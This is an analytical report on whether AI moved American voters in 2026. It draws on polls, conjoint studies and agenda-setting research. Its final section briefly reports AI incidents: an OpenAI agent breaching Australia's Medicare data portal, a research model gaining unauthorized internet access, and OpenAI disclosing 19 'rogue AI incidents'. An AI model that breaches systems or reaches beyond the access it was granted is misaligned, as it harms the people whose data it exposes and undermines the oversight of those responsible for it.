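The score, χ, can be low even for an issue voters care strongly about if most of them agree on it. The question of whether private companies should help provide public health care scored only 0.41, although people heavily penalized candidates whose views were far from their own. Almost 80% wanted little or no private involvement, and fewer than 5% wanted to privatize much or all of the service. In a simpler case with two policies and a penalty of 2 between them, an even split of voters gives a χ of 1.0, while a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. Keeping people in control of AI would probably score low for the same reason, even if voters would severely punish a candidate who opposed it. For issues like these, the penalty is more informative than χ.

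Conjoint experiments can also exaggerate an issue's importance. Hanretty and colleagues acknowledge that people who know only three things about a candidate may give weight to issues they would ignore in a real election. Their experiment left out the candidates' parties. Leeper and Robison gave their invented candidates parties, and party mattered far more than a position on taxes. A conjoint experiment on AI that leaves out party would probably overstate how many votes AI could change.

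### Whether stated importance predicts votes

Niemi and Bartels found no sign that voters give more weight to the issues they call important. Krosnick (1988) argued in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* that such results came from faulty statistics, and that earlier studies had also often done a poor job of measuring how far voters were from candidates on the issues. People tend to assume that a candidate they like agrees with them, so Krosnick used the average of where everyone in the survey placed each candidate instead of each person's own placement.

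The data came from the American election surveys of 1968, 1980 and 1984 and covered 13 issues. Among people who rated an issue's importance lowest, those at the liberal end of the scale were on average 14 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than those at the conservative end. Among people who rated its importance highest, the difference was 42 points. Abortion showed no clear pattern in 1980.

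Krosnick's *Government policy and citizen passion* (1990) is about issue publics, the minorities who care strongly about one issue. It reports that people who attach great importance to their view on a policy tend to think about it often and to see the candidates as further apart on it.

Leeper and Robison found a much weaker relationship between how important people rated an issue and how much it influenced their votes. They ran 48 tests on eight sets of survey data from 1980 to 2008. In 36 tests, the issue had more influence on the votes of people who rated it as more important, but the result was statistically significant in only eight. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. On average, an issue had only about 5 percentage points more influence among people with above-average ratings than among the rest.

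Their conjoint experiment also found little evidence that people give more weight to the issues they rate as more important. People rated five issues about a week before they chose between candidates, and on three of the issues the ratings made almost no difference. On taxing the wealthy, the effect of a candidate's position rose from 0.09 among people who gave the lowest rating to 0.25 among those who gave the highest. On sending ground troops to fight the Islamic State, it fell from 0.28 to 0.05. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers also told some people that a proposed trade agreement probably wouldn't affect them. These people then rated the agreement as less important, but the researchers still found no link between its importance to people and the weight they gave it when they chose.

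Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat party. When Krosnick predicted votes from only people's views on an issue and how important they considered it, views predicted votes significantly better among people who considered the issue more important on eight of the 13 issues. By Leeper and Robison's count, that fell to two issues once Krosnick accounted for party and ideology. Leeper and Robison also accounted for both in their analysis of the election surveys. It isn't obvious which approach is right. Someone who became a Democrat because of welfare policy did vote on welfare, and holding party constant hides that. But if someone calls welfare important because Democrats talk about it, leaving party out makes the issue look more influential than it was.

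The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In 1968, interviewers asked people after the election how important each problem had been in deciding their vote, so a link between their answers and their votes is unsurprising. The later surveys asked how much people cared about what the government did. Researchers also chose the issues in those surveys, which RePass had suspected was a weakness of earlier ones.

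Leeper and Robison's results don't rule out an effect of importance, since few people gave low ratings and many of the estimates were imprecise. Their experiment also showed everyone the candidates' positions on a screen. If people who care about an issue vote on it mainly because they find out where the candidates stand, this would have removed their advantage over other participants. But the experiment's design can't explain the weak results from real elections.

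Hanretty and colleagues compared the average influence of different issues across the public. They did not test whether people who call an issue important give it more weight, so their results could be right even if people are poor judges of their own priorities.

On balance, a person's rating of an issue is weak evidence about their vote, but measures of salience can still help explain elections as a whole. Dennison's review describes the results of using these measures as impressive, but adds that researchers know relatively little about what makes an issue salient. Kustov and Dennison note in Good Authority that, according to some researchers, changes in which issues people care about affect voting patterns more than people's positions on those issues. A national rise in concern can therefore be informative even if it doesn't identify the people whose votes will change.

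### One electorate, three results

Different questions can produce very different results even when nobody's views change. In an invented electorate of 1,000 voters, AI is the most important issue for 10 and the second most important for another 40, usually behind the cost of living. Another 550 rank it third or lower but still consider it very important. The remaining 400 don't consider it very important. A pollster asks all 1,000 voters each question.

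| Question | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem | The 10 who put AI first | 1% |
| Pick two issues from a list | Those 10 and the 40 who put AI second | 5% |
| Rate AI's importance to your vote | Those 50 and the 550 who put AI lower but still call it very important | 60% |

A campaign for AI regulation could truthfully say that 60% of voters call AI very important to their vote, and an AI company that only 1% name it as the top problem. Neither figure measures how many votes AI could change. If 10 voters put AI first and 7 of them already support the candidate they prefer on AI, only the other 3 could switch. But a voter who ranks AI fifth might still choose based on AI if the candidates seem equally good on the first four issues.

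The 1% can also change even if people feel the same about AI. If prices stop rising and AI becomes the top problem for 20 of the 40 voters who put it second, the share who name AI in the open question will rise to 3%. A headline could then report that concern about AI has tripled.

### How to read a poll

The most useful thing to know about a poll is its exact question, including whether it mentioned AI before people could bring it up themselves. It also matters whether people could choose other issues, such as health care and the cost of living, and how many they could pick. A high rating for AI means little without the ratings for other issues. If 90% of people rate the cost of living as important and 60% rate AI as important, AI may be near the bottom of the list.

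It also helps to know who paid for the poll and whether they published all the questions in order. A sponsor can choose a question likely to produce the answer it wants, ask it after several questions about the dangers of AI, or publish only the results it likes. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low figure for data centers, just as a group campaigning against them would want a high one. That is a good reason to examine the question closely, but it doesn't make the figure false. Asking people to name a single issue would have produced a low number whoever paid.

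Polls are comparable over time only if they use the same question, the same answer options and the same kind of respondents. A poll of all adults, for example, includes many people who won't vote. Small percentages need particular caution because 1% of a random sample of 1,000 people is only ten people. A rise from 1% to 2% between two such polls is about the largest that chance alone would commonly produce.

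The most relevant evidence on whether AI will change votes would come from a conjoint experiment that gives the candidates parties and positions on other major issues, or from a panel survey that starts before the campaign. A poll that asks only whether people would be "more likely" to support a candidate can't show how many would switch.

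## What polls show about AI as a voting issue

In US national polls from 2026, the share of people who treated AI, or rules for it, as important ranged from 1% to 91%. The low figures come from questions where people weighed AI against every other issue, and the high ones from questions about AI alone. None of these polls showed people hypothetical candidates with different positions on AI, so none directly measures how much the issue affects their vote. Together, the polls suggest that AI meets one condition for issue voting, because many people say they care about it, but not another, because few see one party as clearly better on it.

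### Naming or choosing a single issue

Gallup's monthly open question about the country's most important problem has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of Americans named in both August and September 2026, up from below 0.5% in May, June and July, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In a sample of 1,000, that increase could mean that six people gave this answer instead of four. July results from Gallup (2026) show that the category had also reached 1% in April and then fallen back.

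People could name more than one problem, and September's answers add up to 133%, so those who mentioned prices first could also name AI. That month, 31% named an economic problem (down from 38% in August), 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 10% named immigration.

Some concern about AI may be counted in other categories, though probably not much of it under jobs. Only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so even if all of them were thinking of automation, the total for AI would be about 2%. Concern about electricity bills is harder to rule out, because someone who blames a data center for a higher bill might answer "the cost of living", which 13% named.

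An issue can be politically important even if few people name it in response to this question. Only 3% named health care in September, although the parties have fought over it for decades.

Asking a broader question and allowing several answers made little difference. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), by the polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to name up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. The question mentioned problems facing the world as well as the United States. AI was still not among the ten most common answers.

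In a July survey of 3,554 adults, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first at 29%, including 15% who mentioned the cost of living. Government ethics and reform followed at 9%, immigration at 7% and health care at 5%. AI fell below 4%, the lowest share that Pew listed.

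AI did no better when pollsters offered it as an answer. In its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested House districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. In the survey, which ran from 5 to 14 May, 1% chose AI. Navigator had not offered AI as an answer in its four earlier surveys, which began in February 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

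One percent of 1,500 people is about 15 people, too few to break down by age or party. A low figure also doesn't necessarily mean that an issue matters little to voters. Housing also got 1%, and the conflict with Iran got 2% while the war was under way, though most voters later said, in October, that the war was among the most important issues in their vote.

A few more people name AI as a top issue when pollsters also ask for a second choice. The survey in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) used this format, with 1,004 likely voters choosing the country's biggest issue from 16 answers and then the second biggest from the remaining 15. When the Republican polling firm Echelon Insights asked for first and second choices in June, 1% put AI first and 4% put it first or second.

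The strongest sign that AI is becoming more important to voters comes from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm. In January it ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that AI was rising faster than any other. AI had plenty of room to rise from that rank, and it was still not close to the top in the polls from May to September that asked people to pick one issue.

In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centers (7% of Democratic staffers and 5% of Republican ones), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. This expectation may be partly self-fulfilling, since politicians who don't think AI will win them votes have little reason to take a distinctive position on it.

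### Rating AI alongside other issues

Many more people pick AI as a voting issue when a pollster asks about it by name and lets them choose several issues. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

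In the same poll, about 4 in 10 registered voters said that new laws regulating AI should be among the next Congress's highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). That is half the share who said the same about lowering the cost of living, but more than the 3 in 10 who wanted to end military aid to Israel, an issue that had divided Democrats in their primary elections.

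About 4 in 10 also gave high priority to investigating the Trump administration, and that demand probably had more effect on votes than the demand for AI laws. In Pew's July survey, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him. Anyone who wanted to check the president knew which party to choose, while someone who wanted AI laws had to find out where the candidates stood, and might learn that neither had said much.

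AI got 1% on an open question and 35% on a rating question, and other issues also show large gaps. Health care got 3% in Gallup's September poll and 69% in AP-NORC's October poll. The war got 7% in the first, under the category "war in the Middle East", and 64% in the second. AI was well behind both issues on either measure, but it was one of many issues that people consider important without putting them first.

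Gallup's October survey of registered voters asked about data centers rather than AI in general. EconoTimes reports that 30% said data center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% each for the economy and health care, apparently from the same poll. Thirty percent is high for so strong an answer about a kind of building that many voters had never thought about a few years earlier. The figure includes both supporters and opponents of data centers, although opponents are much more numerous. In a September Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one.

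In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found in the Gallup data that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. So if more Democrats than Republicans call AI important, they may be especially worried about AI, or they may just have been more concerned about most issues in a year when their party was out of power.

The highest figures come from questions that don't set AI against another issue. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91% considered guardrails for AI important. Disagreeing would be odd, because the word "guardrails" suggests protection and the question, as EconoTimes reports it, mentioned no drawback. The 86% support for independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI development, is more informative because it involves a trade-off. But many people would welcome slower development. In an AP-NORC poll taken the same week, 64% thought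 AI was developing too fast. A harder test would ask whether people would accept higher taxes, lower wages or a senator from the other party in exchange for the standards.

### After the election

The post-election polls produced the same spread of results. In Cygnal's poll, AI got 1% in a ranking of the factors behind people's votes, so it was presumably one of the options and people chose others. In the poll that OpenAI paid for, 3% named data centers as the most important issue. Both figures are close to the 1% that Navigator found in May and Echelon found in June, so there is no sign that the campaign greatly increased the number of people who put AI first. The samples and questions differ too much to rule out a small increase.

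In NBC News's exit poll, however, 56% said that AI and data centers had played a major or crucial part in their vote. This is higher than AP-NORC's 35% from three weeks before, for several possible reasons. NBC's question combined AI with data centers, which were more prominent in many local campaigns. An exit poll also covers only voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other adults. Some voters may have cited data centers to explain a choice they would have made anyway. Neither the 56% nor the 3% measures how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI.

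### What people want from AI policy

In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, and eight in ten said the same about protecting American workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation.

Of these poll results, the one on human control is the most relevant to gradual loss of control, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to address that risk. But respondents may have had quite different things in mind, such as a machine that disobeys orders or a chatbot that rejects their insurance claim with no human to complain to. A resident of Christiano's hypothetical city, where an AI system runs much of the police work under an elected mayor, could want AI under human control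 and believe that it already was.

The survey also does not show which goal people would give up first. Since 80% of the public wants human control and 80% wants to protect workers, at least 60% must want both. Many also want innovation. A law that requires a person to approve every important decision by an AI system would increase human control and might protect workers, but it would hinder innovation somewhat. People who support all three goals might disagree about it.

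The overlap between concerns about jobs and concerns about losing control to AI may matter more than it seems to. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, then a voter who only wants to keep a warehouse job is also helping to prevent gradual loss of control, even without having heard of it. Not every policy for workers would have this effect. Paying people who have lost their jobs would protect their incomes but would not keep firms and governments dependent on their labor.

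People agree less about the speed of development. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said AI was developing too quickly. Among all adults, a quarter were satisfied with the pace and only 8% said it was too slow. A proposal to slow AI down would therefore have majority support, but it would meet more resistance among Republicans than a promise to keep AI under control.

The parties are also divided over AI's environmental impact. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported on a poll by AP-NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago, which found that concern about this impact had grown over the past year. But Labow found that the parties differed more on whether the government should make limiting environmental harm a priority than on human control or jobs. The Democrats also have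 one of their largest leads on environmental policy, so many people who dislike AI for environmental reasons probably vote for them already. Jobs and human control look more promising for winning over new voters.

Dislike of AI is common among people with weaker ties to the parties. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 64% of independents had an unfavorable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats and 60% of women without a college degree. Independents have less party attachment to overcome, so if AI does change votes, they are an obvious group in which to look for the effect. They would still need a reason to think one candidate would handle AI better.

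### Which party people trust on AI

That reason is what most people lack. Pew's July survey asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve kinds of policy. On AI, 51% said neither, by far the highest share for any of the twelve. Daniller and colleagues give these figures, of which the table shows a selection:

| Policy | Agree with Democrats | Agree with Republicans | Agree with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
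| AI | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Budget deficit | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Economy | 37% | 36% | 25% |
| Health care | 42% | 28% | 28% |
| Crime | 29% | 43% | 25% |

The parties look tied on both the economy and AI. On the economy, 73% of adults agree with one party or the other, and the two groups are about the same size. The issue could therefore decide millions of votes on each side without giving either party a net gain. On AI, only 45% agree with either party. On health care, most people take a side and the Democrats have a clear lead. Few people named health care or AI in Gallup's open question, but a Democrat who got voters to think about health care could expect to gain from it, while neither party could count on that with AI.

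Some people who answered "neither" will have known both parties' policies and disliked them, perhaps because they considered both too friendly to AI companies. Others may have had no idea what the policies were. A campaign could teach them, and they might then choose a party on that basis or, as Lenz would expect, adopt the view of the party they already support. People who knew the policies and rejected both would need one of the parties to change.

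Other polls also found no party well ahead. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll that same month. This was the only good result for Republicans in that poll, and they later lost many seats.

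The Fox News poll from April seems to contradict this, with 51% choosing the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. Only 3% didn't choose a party. When AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither, more than a third did. Many of Fox's respondents must therefore have picked a party they wouldn't have picked if "neither" had been an easy option, and presumably they often picked their own. Of the Republicans in the Fox poll, 84% chose the Republicans. The Democrats' lead was also within the margin of error.

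Views of the president's record on AI may be just as general. In September, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, according to Labow, close to his 34% overall approval in Pew's July survey. People could have been giving their overall opinion of Trump, though they may also have judged his AI policies separately and reached a similar verdict.

### How many votes the polls imply

These results can go into the formula for the change in a candidate's margin, although two of the inputs are still guesses. As in the earlier invented example, suppose that 40% of the people who prefer one party on AI don't already vote for it, and that a quarter of these switch. In Pew's survey, 45% agreed with one of the parties on AI. The share who give AI real weight could be the 4% who put it first or second in Echelon's poll or, very generously, the 35% in AP-NORC's. The table compares an almost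 even split among the switchers, like the one Pew found among all adults, with a hypothetical split in which 80% go to the same party.

| Share who give AI weight | How the switchers divide | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23 to 22 | 0.01 points |
| 35% | 23 to 22 | 0.07 points |
| 4% | 80 to 20 | 0.22 points |
| 35% | 80 to 20 | 1.89 points |

If opinion stayed as evenly divided as in July, raising the share of concerned voters from 4% to 35% would add 0.06 points to the margin. Giving one party a clear advantage while the share stayed at 4% would add 0.21 points. Both changes together would shift the margin by almost two points, enough to decide many close races. That estimate is probably too high, since most people who include AI in a long list of important issues wouldn't leave their party over it as readily as those who rank it first or second.

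The even split is also the least certain part of the calculation. Pew asked all adults, and the few who care most about AI may lean more to one side. The split that matters is among people whose party and view on AI conflict, and the Fox poll provides limited evidence about them. In April, 13% of Republicans said that the Democrats would handle AI better, and independents preferred the Democrats by 54% to 46%. Those were the voters a Democratic candidate with a clear position on AI had the best chance of winning. But many of them had probably never thought about the question before the poll, and the economy gave them plenty of other reasons to choose a candidate. In October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026).

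## What makes an issue rise and fall in public attention

AI was often in the news in 2026, yet the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem never rose above 1%. News coverage affects what people worry about, but many problems compete for attention, and most sudden rises in concern fade within months.

### How coverage changes people's priorities

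Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important, whatever their opinions on those issues. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), looked for it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters who hadn't firmly chosen a candidate what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The issues with the most coverage were nearly always the ones voters named most. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

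These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare only five main issues. They would also be high if editors covered what readers already cared about, or if the Vietnam War worried both groups. McCombs and Shaw accepted that the correlations didn't prove that news coverage shaped voters' concerns. But they found evidence against the idea that voters notice only their own side's issues. Among voters who leaned toward a candidate, concerns matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

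Researchers have to change news coverage to find out whether it causes concern. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut to watch recordings of the previous evening's news on four days. The researchers had secretly inserted older stories. In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes about weaknesses in American defenses, and 15 people saw nothing about defense. The first group ranked defense sixth of eight problems beforehand and second a day after the last broadcast, while its rank in the other group stayed the same.

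In a second experiment, stories about pollution moved it from fifth to second in viewers' ranking of problems by importance. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because viewers already rated its importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20. People who knew more about politics tended to argue silently with the stories, and those who argued more changed their priorities less. If that holds for AI, coverage should easily change people's priorities, since few know enough about AI policy to argue with it.

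The same experiments tested priming, in which coverage changes the standard by which people judge a leader. Viewers rated President Jimmy Carter's performance on each problem and overall. In the second experiment, the correlation between the defense rating and the overall rating was 0.88 among people who had seen the defense stories and 0.53 among the rest. For pollution, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.42. With about 15 people in each group, chance could account for some of these differences, and in the first experiment one of three comparisons showed the opposite of the predicted pattern. In *News That Matters* (1987), Iyengar and Kinder presented a longer series of experiments, backed by opinion surveys, and again found that people give prominent issues more weight when they judge a president.

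Lenz's objection to priming is that people adopt their candidate's policy instead of voting on it. This applies less to these experiments, because the viewers judged how well Carter had done rather than whether they agreed with his policies.

Priming changes a leader's overall approval only if people rate the leader differently on the newly prominent issue than on everything else. In the polls from summer and fall 2026, 34% approved of Trump overall and 31% approved of his handling of AI. If news about AI made the issue a tenth of people's overall judgment, his approval would fall by roughly 0.3 points, to 33.7%. His opponents would gain much more if the coverage also convinced people that he had handled AI badly.

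### Competition for attention

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that agenda setting is close to a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains attention only when another loses it. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The audience's capacity is smaller still, since people name no more than four or five issues on average even when surveys set no limit.

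With only two issues, Zhu's model looks like this:

ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the share of people who name the first issue, ΔP is the change in that share, and Q is the share who name the rival issue. M and N are the amounts of recent coverage of the first issue and the rival. The first term is the share of people who switch from the rival to the first issue because of coverage of the first issue, and the second is the share who switch to the rival. The constants b and c measure how strongly coverage of each issue attracts people.

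Suppose 2% of people name AI and 38% name a war, a week's news has 10 stories about AI and 40 about the war, and b and c are both 0.001. AI gains 0.38 points from the war and loses 0.08, so its share rises by 0.30 points that week. If coverage stays the same, AI's share keeps rising to 8%, with the war at 32%, the same one-to-four ratio as the stories. Doubling the coverage of the war would lower AI's eventual share to about 4.4%. In this model, a big rival story limits how far a new issue can rise, but it keeps the issue at 1% only if the issue gets very little coverage or its coverage attracts hardly anyone.

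Zhu tested the full model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. An early version suggested that studies of a single issue overstate the effect of its coverage by 30% to 78% because they leave out competing issues. Zhu found that some issues competed on equal terms, while others drew people from a rival without losing any back. Zhu had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks and estimated the values in between, so the weekly changes are uncertain. According to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022) from CCR, the research center that Zhu directs, a later study of about 60 years of American opinion found that competition between issues was more important than issues rising together or independently.

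The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the clearest example of one issue displacing another. In early September, 39% of Americans named an economic problem when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. In October only 20% did. The country was still in a recession, so the drop must have come from the attacks competing for people's attention. By January the share was back to 33%.

But Gallup's question exaggerates the effect, because most people name only one or two problems. Someone who names only one has to stop naming the economy to name terrorism, even if they worry about the economy as much as before.

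### Alarm, boredom and focusing events

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that public attention to many domestic problems goes through five stages. In the first, the problem exists and experts may worry about it, but the public takes little notice. In the second, something dramatic alarms people, but they are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and a newer problem draws their attention. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began, and the agencies and programs that governments set up during the alarm continue to work on it.

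Downs expected problems to follow this cycle if they hurt a minority of people, result from arrangements that benefit many others, and aren't exciting enough to hold the public's attention. AI fits the second condition, since many people who worry about it also use it.

A focusing event can set off public alarm about an issue. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who developed the idea in the 1990s, described such events as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. He added that the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Congress had been arguing for years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland stressed that an event has more effect when organized groups are ready to use it to argue for a policy.

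The timing gives these groups a reason to prepare. In the United States, the government has tended to create and reorganize the most agencies in a policy area when public concern about it peaks, or just afterward. A short peak can therefore have lasting effects on policy, even if people have stopped thinking about the problem by the next election.

### How long a rise in concern lasts

Gallup's most important problem series shows large differences in how long people keep naming a problem:

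| Problem | Highest share | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 46% in October 2001 | 19% after one year, 11% after five, 1% after nine |
| The economy | 86% in February 2009 | Above 50% until August 2013 |
| Covid-19 | 45% in April 2020 | 20% in January 2022, 1% in July 2022 |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 9% in March 2022 | 1% in July 2022 |
| Abortion | 8% in July 2022 | 4% shortly before the November elections |

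Terrorism comes closest to Downs's cycle. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) reports that less than half a percent of Americans named terrorism as the top U.S. problem in a poll that ended the day before the attacks. Gallup reported at the time that by mid-October, almost three-quarters named terrorism or a related concern, such as fear of war or national security. But the later decline doesn't match Downs's explanation, in which people lose interest once they see the costs. Few Americans named terrorism in 2010, which Gallup attributed mainly to the absence of further major attacks, and perhaps to worry about the economy.

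New attacks and threats briefly revived concern about terrorism. The share of people naming it rose to 8% in early 2010, after a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, and to 4% in September 2014, after the Islamic State beheaded two American journalists. Gallup noted in 2014 that each rise since 2001 had been smaller than the last. That pattern ended in December 2015, when the share reached 16% after a couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Two months later it was down to 7%, according to The Washington Times (2016). In August 2026 it was below 1%, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

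An issue can keep much of its political importance after people stop naming it as the country's most important problem. In August 2010, only 1% of Americans named terrorism, but 75% rated it extremely or very important to their vote. They also expected Republicans in Congress to handle it better than Democrats, by 55% to 31%, so a Republican candidate might have gained by reminding voters of it.

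Concern about the economy lasted much longer and didn't begin with a single event. In Gallup's series, the share naming an economic problem rose from 16% in July 2007 to 61% in April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The economy had already replaced the Iraq war as the top problem in February 2008, according to Gallup's *Economy Surpasses Iraq as Most Important Problem*. The financial crisis pushed the share naming an economic problem from 60% in September to 77% in November. That share stayed above 50% in every poll from March 2008 to August 2013, nearly five and a half years.

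News coverage can't be the main reason public concern about unemployment lasted so long. Unemployment was still above 7% in the summer of 2013, and people who had lost a job or feared losing one didn't need the news to remind them. Inflation had a similar effect from 1978 to 1981, when more than half of Americans consistently told Gallup it was the country's most important problem, with a peak of 83% in October 1978.

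Many people stop naming a problem they haven't personally experienced, even while it stays in the news. Only 1% named the war in Ukraine in July 2022, when it was still a dominant story. The hearings on the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 also got heavy coverage that summer, but so few people mentioned them that Gallup didn't give them a category.

The rise in concern about abortion was small and brief. On 2 May 2022, news organizations reported that the Supreme Court was about to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. That month, 5% named abortion. The figure fell in June. The court issued its decision, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, on 24 June, and the figure reached a record 8% in July. The July figure was 13% among Democrats and Democratic leaners and 4% among Republicans and Republican leaners.

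By the time the November elections approached, the overall share had halved. Yet Gallup's *U.S. Public Opinion and the Election* reported then that about a quarter of Americans would vote only for a candidate who shared their position on abortion, close to the record 27% of registered voters in May (Gallup, *Abortion Poised to Be a Bigger Voting Issue Than in Past*). Three months after the ruling, the Survey Center on American Life (2022) found that Americans were following news about abortion far more closely than news about the elections. Responses to the most important problem question showed the initial reaction to the ruling but not how long people stayed concerned about abortion.

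### Climate change, a slow problem

Climate change has never risen in public attention as these issues did. Very few people named it in response to the standard question in the 2009 survey by Yeager and colleagues. In July 2022, during record heat and flooding, 3% of respondents to Gallup's poll named the weather, the environment or climate change, including 6% of Democrats and no Republicans. From March to September 2026, the share was never above 1%.

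Heat waves and floods are sudden and harmful, so they meet most of Birkland's description. But each one ends, and people can see it as bad weather. A terrorist attack has an obvious culprit, while scientists need statistics to show how much climate change contributed to a particular flood. Between disasters, climate change worsens too gradually to be news on any given day.

A party in power can act on a problem that matters to its own supporters even if few voters put it first. In August 2022, a month after that 3% figure, Democrats held both houses of Congress and passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest package of climate spending in American history.

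A gradual loss of control over AI would probably look more like climate change than like the September 11 attacks. Its effects might appear as a rejected insurance claim or a round of layoffs, which people could blame on a greedy company. Public attention would then depend on events that made the larger change visible.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 might have served that purpose. In April, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of a leap in its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after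 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 rogue AI incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

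Gallup's interviews were not always timed to record a reaction. From April to July, they began on the first of the month and lasted 15 to 19 days. The August interviews began on the 3rd, so most probably took place before the first pause. The September interviews began on the 1st and had probably ended by the time the second pause started.

| Event | First Gallup poll to begin afterward | Share naming computers or technology |
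|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | 1–17 May | Below 0.5% |
| OpenAI announces its first pause, 18 August | September | 1%, as in August |
| Australia's government learns of the Medicare breach, September | None through September | – |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | None through September | – |

Only the first two events are fair tests. Gallup found 1% in its poll of 1 to 15 April, which may have included some early reaction to Anthropic's announcement. But figures that Gallup (2026) published in May show that the category had also reached 1% in December 2025, before any of these events. The nearest evidence for the later events is Cygnal's post-election poll, in which AI again got 1%, though on a different question.

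Polls of about 1,000 people can miss a small reaction but not one as large as the reaction to *Dobbs*. If just 2% of adults would have named AI in May, Gallup would have expected about 20 such answers in its sample and almost certainly found more than the four or five that round down to zero. Worry about AI hacking did not show up under national security either, which 2% named in April and 1% in May.

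The reaction may have been weak partly because these events had no identifiable victims. Anthropic was trying to prevent harm that hadn't happened, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The breach also lacked another feature of Birkland's focusing events, because officials found out about it months later. But identifiable victims may not be enough to draw public attention. Starting in 2024, parents sued the chatbot companies Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers, yet technology hadn't risen above 1% in Gallup's poll.

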